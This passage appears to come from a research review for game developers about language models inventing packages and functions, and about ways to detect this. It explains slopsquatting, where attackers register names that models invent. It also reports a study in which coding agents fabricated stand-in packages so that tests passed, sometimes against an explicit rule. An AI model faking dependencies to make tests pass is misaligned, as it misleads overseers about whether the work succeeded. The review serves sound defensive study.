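| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Answers with an invention | Answers without usable code | Answers with an invention, among those with usable code |
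|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per answer. Much of this contrast comes from refusals, which Churilov defines as answers where the model declined or returned no usable code. Refusals contain no package names, so they lower the rate per answer without affecting the rate per mention. Without them, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per answer is in the middle of the group. That comparison is still uncertain, because the model may have refused the requests on which it would have invented the most packages. Churilov also ran it at its minimal effort setting to save money, which may have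 affected the result.

All five models have hallucination rates between that of the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 now performs about as well as its commercial rivals, but the lowest rate has barely changed. The comparison across years is approximate because Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

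Every model now invents packages more often for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. Churilov suggests, though nobody has tested this, that models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, because Python names follow several styles and a package's name often differs from its module's. The type of request mattered about as much as the language. Across the five models, the rate was 2.28% for older Stack Overflow questions and 5.44% for tasks that a model had written from descriptions of packages popular in 2023. A studio that works with newer or less familiar libraries should therefore expect more invented packages than one that asks common questions.

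### What the correction removed

In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. For those versions, he compared names with package lists from 2025 and counted some module names as packages. For version 4, he checked each remaining name against the live registries on 7 and 8 November, with two methods per registry and in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

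The correction reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 it removed, 189 were module names of real packages in correct import statements. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and the other 12 were mostly names whose status Churilov could not determine. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

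Some false alarms probably remain, because the table Churilov used to match modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. The extraction program also missed packages listed in requirements files or installed with tools such as yarn, and it read only the first name after "pip install".

The correction also shortened the list of names that all five models had invented, from 127 to 104. Of the 104, 88 were for Python and 16 for JavaScript, and 54 were one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming habits too far. These shared names make up about 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study. In the 2024 data, 81% of distinct invented names came from only one model.

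### Why a repeated invention is a security risk

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can look for a name that models keep inventing and publish a malicious package under it. If a model later suggests that name to a developer who installs the package without checking it, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

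The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names. A name that a model invents once is of little use to an attacker, but one that appears in ten runs out of ten will probably reach other people who ask similar questions. A name that all five models invent can reach the users of several companies' models. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds, and the simplest check, looking the package up in the registry, confirms only that it exists.

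The registries block some of these names. Churilov sent an earlier version of the shared list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. PyPI's rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

On 30 April 2026, a day after sending the list, Churilov accidentally put it in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. This provided evidence on whether publishing such a list attracts attackers. By November, people had registered about 1% of both the published invented names (1 of 104) and the unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

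A stricter comparison used only unpublished names that four of the five models had invented and matched them with published names by frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on registration runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

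Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so registration does not prove an attack either. Churilov found that one of the 25 packages had carried malware, which npm removed. The registered name from the published list belonged to an empty package. Most of the others contained files that Churilov did not inspect.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware before the tests. Ten were Python packages that PyPI had since deleted. The other 13 were npm packages that npm had replaced with harmless placeholders. Those 13 names still existed, so they do not count as hallucinations, although no developer should use them.

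### Crates and modules in Rust

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) reported a much higher rate for Rust, a language used for some game engines. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 programming tasks drawn from Stack Overflow, documented functions in open-source projects and descriptions of popular crates. Of the 48,494 crate references in the resulting code, 10,779 (22.23%) matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, 26.90%.

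This rate probably overestimates the share of invented packages. Zheng and colleagues found that 45% of the unmatched names were real modules that the code had referred to as if they were crates. The most frequent was "thread", which belongs to Rust's standard library. Without these modules, the rate would be about 12%.

Some of the rest may also be extraction errors. The researchers counted the first part of any path, such as "thread" in "thread::spawn", as a crate reference. That expression is correct if the script has already imported the thread module, but the stated extraction rules make no exception for this. Five of the ten most frequent "crates", including "trefcell" and "thashset", look like standard Rust types with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character.

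Similar doubts apply to the finding that 86% of the invented names, excluding the module errors, were within five characters of a real crate's name. For example, the researchers treat "httpresponse" as a misspelling of the crate "http-response", but it could equally be an ordinary type, HttpResponse, converted to lower case.

Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model's rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% at temperatures from 0 to 5, whereas Spracklen and colleagues saw a steep rise in open models. Rust may differ, as Zheng and colleagues believe. The software running the model may also have removed unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, which would keep the output orderly even at 5. Misread module names, which are common in correct code at any temperature, could also have hidden a change in the number of names the model actually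 invented.

An invented package name is a less direct security risk in a Rust source file than in the install commands of the other studies. Naming a crate in a source file downloads nothing until someone adds the crate to the project's list of dependencies. Until then, an invented name only makes the build fail.

### Requests for things that do not exist

In the studies so far, the model introduces the false name, but a developer can also introduce one, for example by misremembering a plug-in. Dasu and colleagues tested models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some named a package, function or compiler option that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, to see whether models that refuse the impossible ones also refuse these.

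They sent the requests to 17 open-weight models, nearly always at temperature zero, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the answers. Its classifications matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The models hallucinated answers to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining answers were sensible, such as correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 satisfiable requests.

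The results varied widely with what the request named.

| What the request named | Share of hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package | 94% |
| Nonexistent Rust crate | 87% |
| Nonexistent C header file | 76% |
| Nonexistent Python package | 63% |
| Nonexistent Java function or class | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

Models noticed typing errors far more often than plausible names that nobody had registered. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, which can be found by reasoning about the algorithm. Hallucination rates on these fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. The rate fell only from 100% to 85% for nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates, whose existence a model cannot determine by reasoning.

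The hallucination rate also varied with how the request was phrased. It was 64% when the request was for an example to use in internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. Each task was phrased only one way, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. In 19% of the hallucinated answers, the model warned that something in the code might not exist or work, but wrote the code anyway. A developer who copies only the code would miss the warning.

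These percentages can't be compared with Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0%. Dasu and colleagues put the false name in the prompt and measured how often the model accepted it, while Churilov measured how often models invent names themselves. Dasu and colleagues also tested no closed commercial models, and their prompts are deliberately difficult.

A registry lookup would not catch an invented function inside a real package. When Dasu and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human labels, they found several answers to requests that could be met that called nonexistent functions in real packages. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the impossible requests, invented two methods in Java's standard library on a possible task. There is no count of invented functions comparable to the large studies of packages, so the 3.6% to 5.0% range is weak evidence of how often a model will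 call a missing method in a game engine.

### What changes when the model can look things up

All these models answered without access to a registry, a compiler or documentation. A coding agent can search for a package before naming it, or try to install it and read the error message. Churilov did not study agents but notes that retrieving information could eliminate these hallucinations. An agent should at least notice most unregistered names, but if an attacker has registered an invented name, the package installs without an error. None of these studies measured how often agents install such packages.

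An agent that notices a missing package may also fail to respond honestly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that prepare a project so that its tests can run. Each test project needed a package that the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server or came only from a vendor. Game studios have the same problem with console development kits, which manufacturers give only to approved developers.

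The agents usually tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stand-in that made the tests pass. In one set of experiments, the model Qwen3.5 Plus did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt. In three other projects, the missing parts were available from public sources, and the agent found and restored them correctly.

Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated the package in any of 16 runs. The sample is small, and the same approach worked in one of the two existing agents only with a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

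## Experiments on automatic detection and selection

Automatic checks can take place before a model generates anything, during generation, on the finished text, or while the program runs. Early checks save the most work, but many errors appear only when the program runs.

### Supplying current documentation

The earliest measure is to put the relevant facts in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the request and adds them to the prompt. For a Godot 4 script, it could add the current documentation entry for move_and_slide.

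A second search after the first draft can help because the draft indicates which function the code needs. If the draft calls the nonexistent GameObject.FindWithLayer, a search for similar names would find FindWithTag. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite an experiment by Eghbali and Pradel in which plain retrieval reduced hallucinations by 3% and repeated retrieval improved the match with the correct imports by 15%. The experiment did not confirm that the code ran. Retrieval also fails when the search finds the wrong page, and the model can fail to use the right page even when the search finds it.

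### Restricting the model while it writes

In constrained generation, a checker tests each token as the model draws it. If no valid program could begin with the code so far, including that token, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model draws again. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it is built to check complete programs and would reject every unfinished one.

Enforcing syntax rules alone prevents few compilation errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that syntax caused only 6% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. The team therefore built a checker that tracks declared names and their types. In one example, a model had written "parseInt(num", where num is a number and parseInt requires text.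 The checker blocked the model from ending the argument there, and the model continued with ".toString()", which converts the number to text.

Six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote short TypeScript functions for two problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP. The type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax perfectly would have cut it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The number of correct programs rose much less, by 3.5% on average. For example, Qwen2.5 32B's share of correct programs on HumanEval rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Generation took about 39% longer on one set and 52% longer on the other.

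The arrow script shows how code can compile and still be wrong. The checker would reject a call to ApplyDamage if the enemy class lacks that method. But if the class has a method named Heal that takes a number, the checker would accept a call to it, and the arrow would heal the enemy. A constraint can also push a model into text it handles badly. When the checker kept CodeLlama 34B from using a nonexistent sort method, the model wrote a long chain of text conversions instead and never finished the program.

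Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried a narrower constraint for Python, with rules generated from the descriptions inside each library. On the Odex benchmark, it reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that used nonexistent library features from 6.0% to 4.4%. The share of correct answers also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%, partly because the descriptions are incomplete, so the rules ban some valid code. Both methods need access to the model's token probabilities, so in practice they suit studios that run an open-weight model.

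### Looking up names

After a model finishes generating text, a program can look up the package names in a registry before the developer installs anything. This check misses invented functions in real packages and invented package names that an attacker has since registered.

An approved list is stricter because it contains only packages that the studio has reviewed. It blocks the attacker's package along with every other unfamiliar one. It also causes delays, since someone has to review each legitimate new package.

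Developers can check game content the same way. If a generated quest requires a silver key, a lookup in the game's item table shows whether the key exists, but not whether the player can reach it.

### What static analysis catches

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, much as a C# compiler does. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many library hallucinations these tools find in Python code and estimated the maximum they could find.

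The study collected answers from six models to three sets of tasks that require libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data-science libraries, Odex covers 79 libraries and BigCodeBench covers 139. According to the study's summary, 8.1% to 40% of answers contained library hallucinations, although its detailed figures for the three small models range from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The researchers tested the rules they had generated from library descriptions, along with two standard tools, Mypy and Pyright. Mypy relies mainly on type annotations, while Pyright also infers unannotated types. Pyright usually did best, and the table shows the share of library hallucinations it flagged.

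| Model that wrote the code | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 85% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 71% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Granite 3B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39% | 31% | 44% |

The generated rules flagged only 6% to 20%. Across all error types, Pyright flagged 16% to 82% of the faulty programs. It also raised many false alarms. Only 28% of the GPT-3.5 answers to BigCodeBench that it flagged contained an error.

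The researchers examined 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand to find the limits of the approach. They checked whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the warning concerned the hallucination, and whether any static tool could plausibly have found it.

| Share of the sample | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
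| Within reach of a static tool | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The last row gives the estimated maximum, 48.5% to 77%. It is based on human judgement, though two annotators agreed well on the third of the sample that both labelled. Existing tools correctly identified about half of this maximum on DS-1000, a fifth on BigCodeBench and an eighteenth on Odex. The Odex sample also has far fewer flags than the first table would suggest, and the study doesn't fully explain the difference.

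Static tools could detect more errors if they tracked values through a program. In some data-science code, the same operation returns one type of object for a single column and another type for two, so a tool needs the input to determine the output's type. Static tools can't detect other errors because they depend on the data itself or on a request that doesn't specify its inputs and outputs. Underspecified requests caused 37% of the sampled cases on Odex and 34% on BigCodeBench, but only 1% on DS-1000, which has much longer prompts. More detailed requests may therefore prevent some errors that no static tool can find.

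Automatic checks can miss similar errors in game code. In Unity, the call GameObject.FindWithTag("Enmy") passes a type check because the argument is a string, even if the project has no "Enmy" tag.

Finding errors also did little to produce correct programs. The researchers asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to repair faulty answers using Pyright's report. For Claude 3 on DS-1000, the share of answers that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. o3-mini raised the share of correct answers by the same amount without the report.

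### Tests that share the code's mistake

Running tests catches wrong behaviour that a type check can't, provided that someone knows what the right behaviour is. Developers often ask the model that wrote the code to write the tests too. Suppose an arrow should do 20 points of damage minus the target's armour, but never less than zero. If the model's code leaves out the lower limit, an enemy with 25 points of armour gains 5 points of health. When the model then writes a test with this code in its context, it may well derive the expected damage from the code and write −5, so the test passes despite the bug.

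Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this happens. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, wrote ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept one faulty solution per task and asked the models to write tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

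Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests from a fresh conversation that contained only the task description detected 25%. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that it mostly followed the code. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Asking it to check its own tests nearly doubled the number of tests from Claude Haiku 4.5, but those tests still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

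Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, although its tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average. The problem was probably the assertions, which state what the result should be. A model that misreads the request once can misread it again in a fresh conversation. The detection rates don't apply to everyday code, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. They also excluded programs that crashed, which would rule out most programs that call invented methods.

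### Choosing the candidate that behaves like the others

Without reliable tests, a program can compare candidates with each other. This is differential testing: it runs several versions on the same inputs and looks for different results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, built a system named DiffCodeGen that uses it to select a candidate:

1. A model writes 18 candidates, for example by sampling at a temperature of 0.7.
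2. A fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, works on one candidate for a minute.
3. The system runs every candidate on the resulting inputs. The distance between two candidates is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
4. It sorts the candidates into two groups by distance and, from the larger group, picks the one closest to the rest.

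On LiveCodeBench, this raised the share of problems solved from 82.5% to 87.1% for GPT-5 nano, from 59.8% to 65.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 44.6% to 46.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. On an earlier set of problems, GPT-4.1 nano solved 47.4% with one candidate, 51.9% with four and 54.4% with 18.

Many game scripts would be harder to compare. A script that drops random loot gives different results on every run, so DiffCodeGen would treat two correct versions as different unless both used the same random numbers. The fuzzer also works best with simple inputs such as numbers and text, but an enemy script may need a scene to run in.

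### When most candidates are wrong

DiffCodeGen assumes that the largest group is right. Suppose five candidates each have a 30% chance of making the armour mistake, and all the faulty ones behave alike. The majority is then wrong 16% of the time. But if each candidate has a 70% chance of making the mistake, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, and with 15 candidates it is wrong 95% of the time. Although the draws are independent, they all come from the same model, so adding candidates makes the majority more likely to match the model's usual reading of the request, even when that reading is wrong.

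Combining programs from different models improves reliability somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs for 224 contest problems from twelve models in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and had the rest vote on each result. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the share of problems handled without a failure, from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for groups of five from a single model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Programs failed together most often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

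Voting worked better in another experiment, where the programs were already nearly right. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures.

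Two checks that share a component may both miss an error in it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which both verification programs imported the same wrong constants. The error was discovered only when someone went back to the documentation of the original data. In a game, a damage script with wrong values would likewise pass its test if both read those values from the same faulty table.

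### Estimating uncertainty

Disagreement can also indicate that the model is unsure. The probabilities the model gave to its own tokens would be a simpler signal, but *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that averaging them over a whole program hides the few tokens that matter. If a 200-token script contains one method name with a probability of 50% and every other token is certain, the average is 99.75%.

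Comparing behaviour avoids this problem. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence, I, as the probability that two independently generated programs give different results on a random input. If E is the probability that one program is wrong on such an input, then

I ≤ 2E

When each input has one right answer, two programs can give different outputs only if at least one is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the chance that they differ is at most 2E. Any difference therefore proves that the model makes errors on the task. Comparing ten programs per task flagged about two thirds of the tasks on which models made errors, without false alarms.

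The formula gives no upper limit on E. If every candidate makes the armour mistake, I is zero, but E can still be large. The guarantee also does not hold when several answers are acceptable, as with two equally short paths through a maze or two good lines of dialogue.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also take into account how much the programs differ. They group candidates that give identical results and compute

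uncertainty = Σ p_i d_i

where p_i is the share of candidates in group i and d_i is the distance between that group's results and those of the program the developer would receive. Suppose seven of ten candidates match that program, two differ from it on 10% of inputs and one differs on all of them. The uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If all three differed on every input, it would be 0.3.

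The researchers measured how well this score separates right programs from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Claude Opus 4.5 on LiveCodeBench, the score's AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.606 for the incoherence method. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.844 on LiveCodeBench but only 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where tasks often have several valid results.

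A higher temperature made the score more informative. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC rose from 0.779 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.853 at 0.8, because the candidates varied more. A studio could sample at a higher temperature to find doubtful tasks, even if it prefers a lower one for the code it keeps. Adding other models may also help, since *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that pooled samples from several models predict correctness better than samples from one.

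Developers can use an uncertainty score to choose which scripts to read first, and tools can use it to choose which ones to withhold. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and David in which withholding uncertain programs reduced the number of wrong ones to almost zero. A threshold that strict can also withhold many correct programs.

### Asking a second model to judge

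A model can judge qualities that the other checks can't measure, such as whether a line of dialogue suits a character. Its judgement of code is easier to test. Miranda-Pena and colleagues showed o3-mini each program and asked whether it would run. On DS-1000, o3-mini caught 26% to 29% of the library hallucinations from the three commercial models, while Pyright caught 75% to 85%. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, o3-mini caught 78% and Pyright caught 39%.

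In the DiffCodeGen experiment, the researchers compared judges for selecting among candidates. They replaced the grouping step with GPT-4.1 mini, which either scored each candidate or compared candidates in pairs. They also tried a reward model, a model trained to score answers. All the selectors had access to the results of running the candidates. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

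| Model that wrote the code | One candidate | Largest group | Judge scores each | Judge compares pairs | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44.6% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.4% |

The judge clearly beat grouping only for GPT-4.1 nano, the one model in the table weaker than the judge. Scoring used about 14 million tokens per evaluation and pairwise comparison about 100 million, whereas grouping used none. A judge is therefore most useful when it is stronger than the generator or when no program can compare the results, as with dialogue.

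### Generating until a validator accepts

All these checks let some bad candidates through, and a system that keeps generating until one passes will sometimes deliver them. Let g be the share of good candidates, a the share of good ones that the validator accepts, and b the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share of bad candidates among those accepted is

P(bad | accepted) = (1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b)

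Suppose the validator accepts 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If 90% of candidates are good, bad candidates make up 0.01 / 0.865, or about 1.2%, of those accepted. If a higher temperature lowers the share of good candidates to 50%, bad ones make up 0.05 / 0.525, or about 9.5%, of those accepted. The table adds a stricter validator and shows the effect on a ten-question quiz.

| Good candidates | Bad ones accepted by the validator | Average number of tries | Bad among accepted | All ten questions sound |
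|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 89% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.9 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.0% | 90% |

With the first validator, the higher temperature adds less than one try per question, so the developer might not notice a problem, but the share of bad questions that reach players is eight times as high. With the stricter validator, the game can use the higher temperature and still be about as reliable as before.

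A second validator can provide that strictness if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two validators that each accept 10% of bad candidates will both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if they make the same errors. The game also has to limit how many candidates it generates while a player waits. At the higher temperature, the first validator rejects three candidates in a row about 11% of the time, so the game needs a question that someone has already approved as a fallback.

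## Tests of generated code inside game engines

The checks in the previous section work best on a program that takes an input and returns a result. A game script runs inside an engine, alongside many things that are not code. Developers use the engine's editor to build scenes, such as levels or menus, which the engine saves in its own files. A scene is a tree of objects, and each object can have a picture, a collision shape, a script and many settings. During play, the engine reads the player's input, moves objects in small time steps and calls the scripts' functions at set moments, such as when a scene loads or two objects touch.

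A script can compile and still fail in the game, because it also has to work with the scene, assets, input, timing and stored state. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of faults in projects that compile and launch: a reference to the wrong object, a character that sinks through the floor, and an interface that never updates.

### Five checks on one door

Suppose a developer asks for a door in Unity that opens once the player has collected three keys. The generated code has to pass five checks in turn:

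1. It compiles. The key's script calls a function named AddKey in the door's script, and the compiler rejects the call if no such function exists.
2. The scene loads. The scene's file records which script and picture each object uses. If an agent edits this file and enters a wrong identifier, the scene opens with the door's script missing.
3. The game runs. The key's script has a field that should point to the door. If the field is empty, the game starts normally and reports an error only when the player touches the first key.
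4. The game reaches the right state. The door should stay shut with two keys and open with three. If the player character has separate collision shapes for body and feet, touching a key can call AddKey twice, and the door opens after the second key.
5. The game plays as requested. The picture of the door may swing open while its collision shape stays in place, so the player still can't get through. Or the third key may be behind the door.

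Some faults take even longer to appear, such as a key count that isn't reset when the player restarts the level, which leaves the door open from the beginning. A program can run the first four checks by reading the engine's messages and the game's variables, but the fifth requires playing the game, by hand or with recorded input.

### A census of compiler errors in Unity

Liu and Tatar (2026), in *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes*, tested scripts that models wrote without being able to see the project, run the code or correct it. They took 26 player goals, such as Stealth, Rescue and Capture, from a catalogue of game design patterns. For each goal, they asked four open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters for one Unity script that would build a small playable scene. The largest model wrote both scripts that build the scene in the editor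 and scripts that build it when the game starts. With four kinds of prompt and 20 repetitions of each combination, this gave 10,400 scripts.

None of them produced a runnable scene. The table averages the published outcomes over the four kinds of prompt.

| Model | No usable code | Compiler errors | Compiled, but could not start | Runnable scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
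| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 62% | 17% | 21% | 0% |
| Codestral 22B | 30% | 45% | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, in the editor | 6% | 61% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, at game start | 75% | 19% | 7% | 0% |

About a fifth of all scripts compiled but still failed because they lacked the entry point that the test program needed to start building the scene. Typically, the model had written a sound component for a single object instead of a script that builds the whole scene, which Liu and Tatar attribute to the wording of the prompt. The success rate of zero therefore partly reflects a demanding and easily misread task. When the prompt only described the goal, 52% of the scripts compiled.

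With the other prompts, the model first wrote a structured plan of the scene's objects, scripts and rules, then wrote code from it. Stricter plan formats often made the results worse. For Qwen3-Coder in the editor, the share of scripts that compiled fell from 76.5% without a plan to 3.5% with the strictest format. The plan made the scripts longer and more ambitious but added no facts about the engine.

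The compiler reported 90,673 errors, including 2,066 in one script. The most common were general syntax errors (32%), missing semicolons (18%) and references to types that do not exist (14%). Codestral produced 76% of all errors, because it often stopped writing C# partway through and continued with documentation, which the compiler rejected line by line.

Liu and Tatar classify 18 of the 99 kinds of error as gaps in engine knowledge, such as missing types, missing functions and misuse of existing ones. These 18 kinds account for 16% of all errors, a low share mainly because Codestral's broken text caused many errors of other kinds. For Qwen3-Coder in the editor, missing types and missing type members made up 74% of the errors.

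Even so, many of these errors may have little to do with the engine. In one Stealth script, the model attached components such as GuardAI to its objects but never defined them, and the compiler reported 31 errors, one for each mention. Liu and Tatar interpret this as the model treating GuardAI as something Unity provides. The class could equally be unfinished work, because Unity developers normally write such a class themselves, and the model's own plan had listed it as a script. The distinction matters because documentation can correct a mistake about what Unity provides but can't supply the guard's behaviour.

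### Four benchmarks for coding agents

Coding agents work under much better conditions because they can read the project, launch the engine and correct the errors it reports. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, only 2.27% of runs ended with a project that did not compile. The models were also newer and mostly much larger than those in the census, so feedback explains only part of the difference.

Four benchmarks test such agents. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turns online tutorials into tasks such as adding a minimap or choosing the frames of a walking animation. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks about the rules of a game. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 41 complete games built for the benchmark, which agents must recreate, finish, repair or port. The fourth benchmark, by Zhou and colleagues (2026), most of them at Unity China,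 tests skills such as animation, physics and scene construction. The table gives the best result in each paper.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameDevBench | 333 in Godot | Tests inside the engine, pass or fail | 53.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GameLogicBench | 72 in Godot | 1,451 test cases that check rules throughout play | 52.8% (Claude Opus 5) |
| UnityBench-Mini3D | 77 in Unity | 1,178 tests inside the engine, with partial credit | 72.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
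| SWE-Game | 247 in Godot, 41 of them ports to Unity | Engine checks and replayed input, plus a visual score for most task types | 50.4 to 83.5 points out of 100, depending on the type of task (Claude Opus 5) |

These figures don't show which benchmark is hardest. If an agent builds a door that passes nine out of ten tests, it earns 90% of the credit on UnityBench-Mini3D and none on GameLogicBench. GameDevBench also tested older models than the others did. None of the four tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may well do better.

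Scores also depend on the agent program, which connects the model to its tools. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored between 38.7% and 65.0% on UnityBench-Mini3D across three agent programs. When the researchers removed one program's dedicated Unity tools and left the agent with a command line, the scores of three models fell by 2 to 7 percentage points.

Agents had most trouble with the parts of a game outside its scripts. Chi and colleagues found that agents often put objects at the wrong level of the scene tree, picked the wrong pictures, or left out signals, the messages Godot objects send each other when something happens. Agents solved 51% of gameplay logic tasks on average, but only 33% of 2D graphics tasks. In Unity, they averaged 71% on particles and shaders and 44% on scene construction, which requires arranging many connected objects. Stronger agents' failures less often involved missing or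 incomplete work and more often involved wrong positions, sizes or numbers. With Google's Antigravity, one of the weakest agent programs, 43% of failed tests were of the first kind and 10% of the second. With OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 21% and 34%.

Results differ on whether agents benefit from seeing the game. Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 screenshots of the editor and instructions for recording video, and its success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0%. Zhou and colleagues removed visual input in three runs, and scores rose by 1 to 2 points. The difference may be due to the tasks. An agent has to look at a sheet of drawings to find the attack animation, but it can read the positions of objects directly because Unity stores them as text.

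### Rules that must hold throughout play

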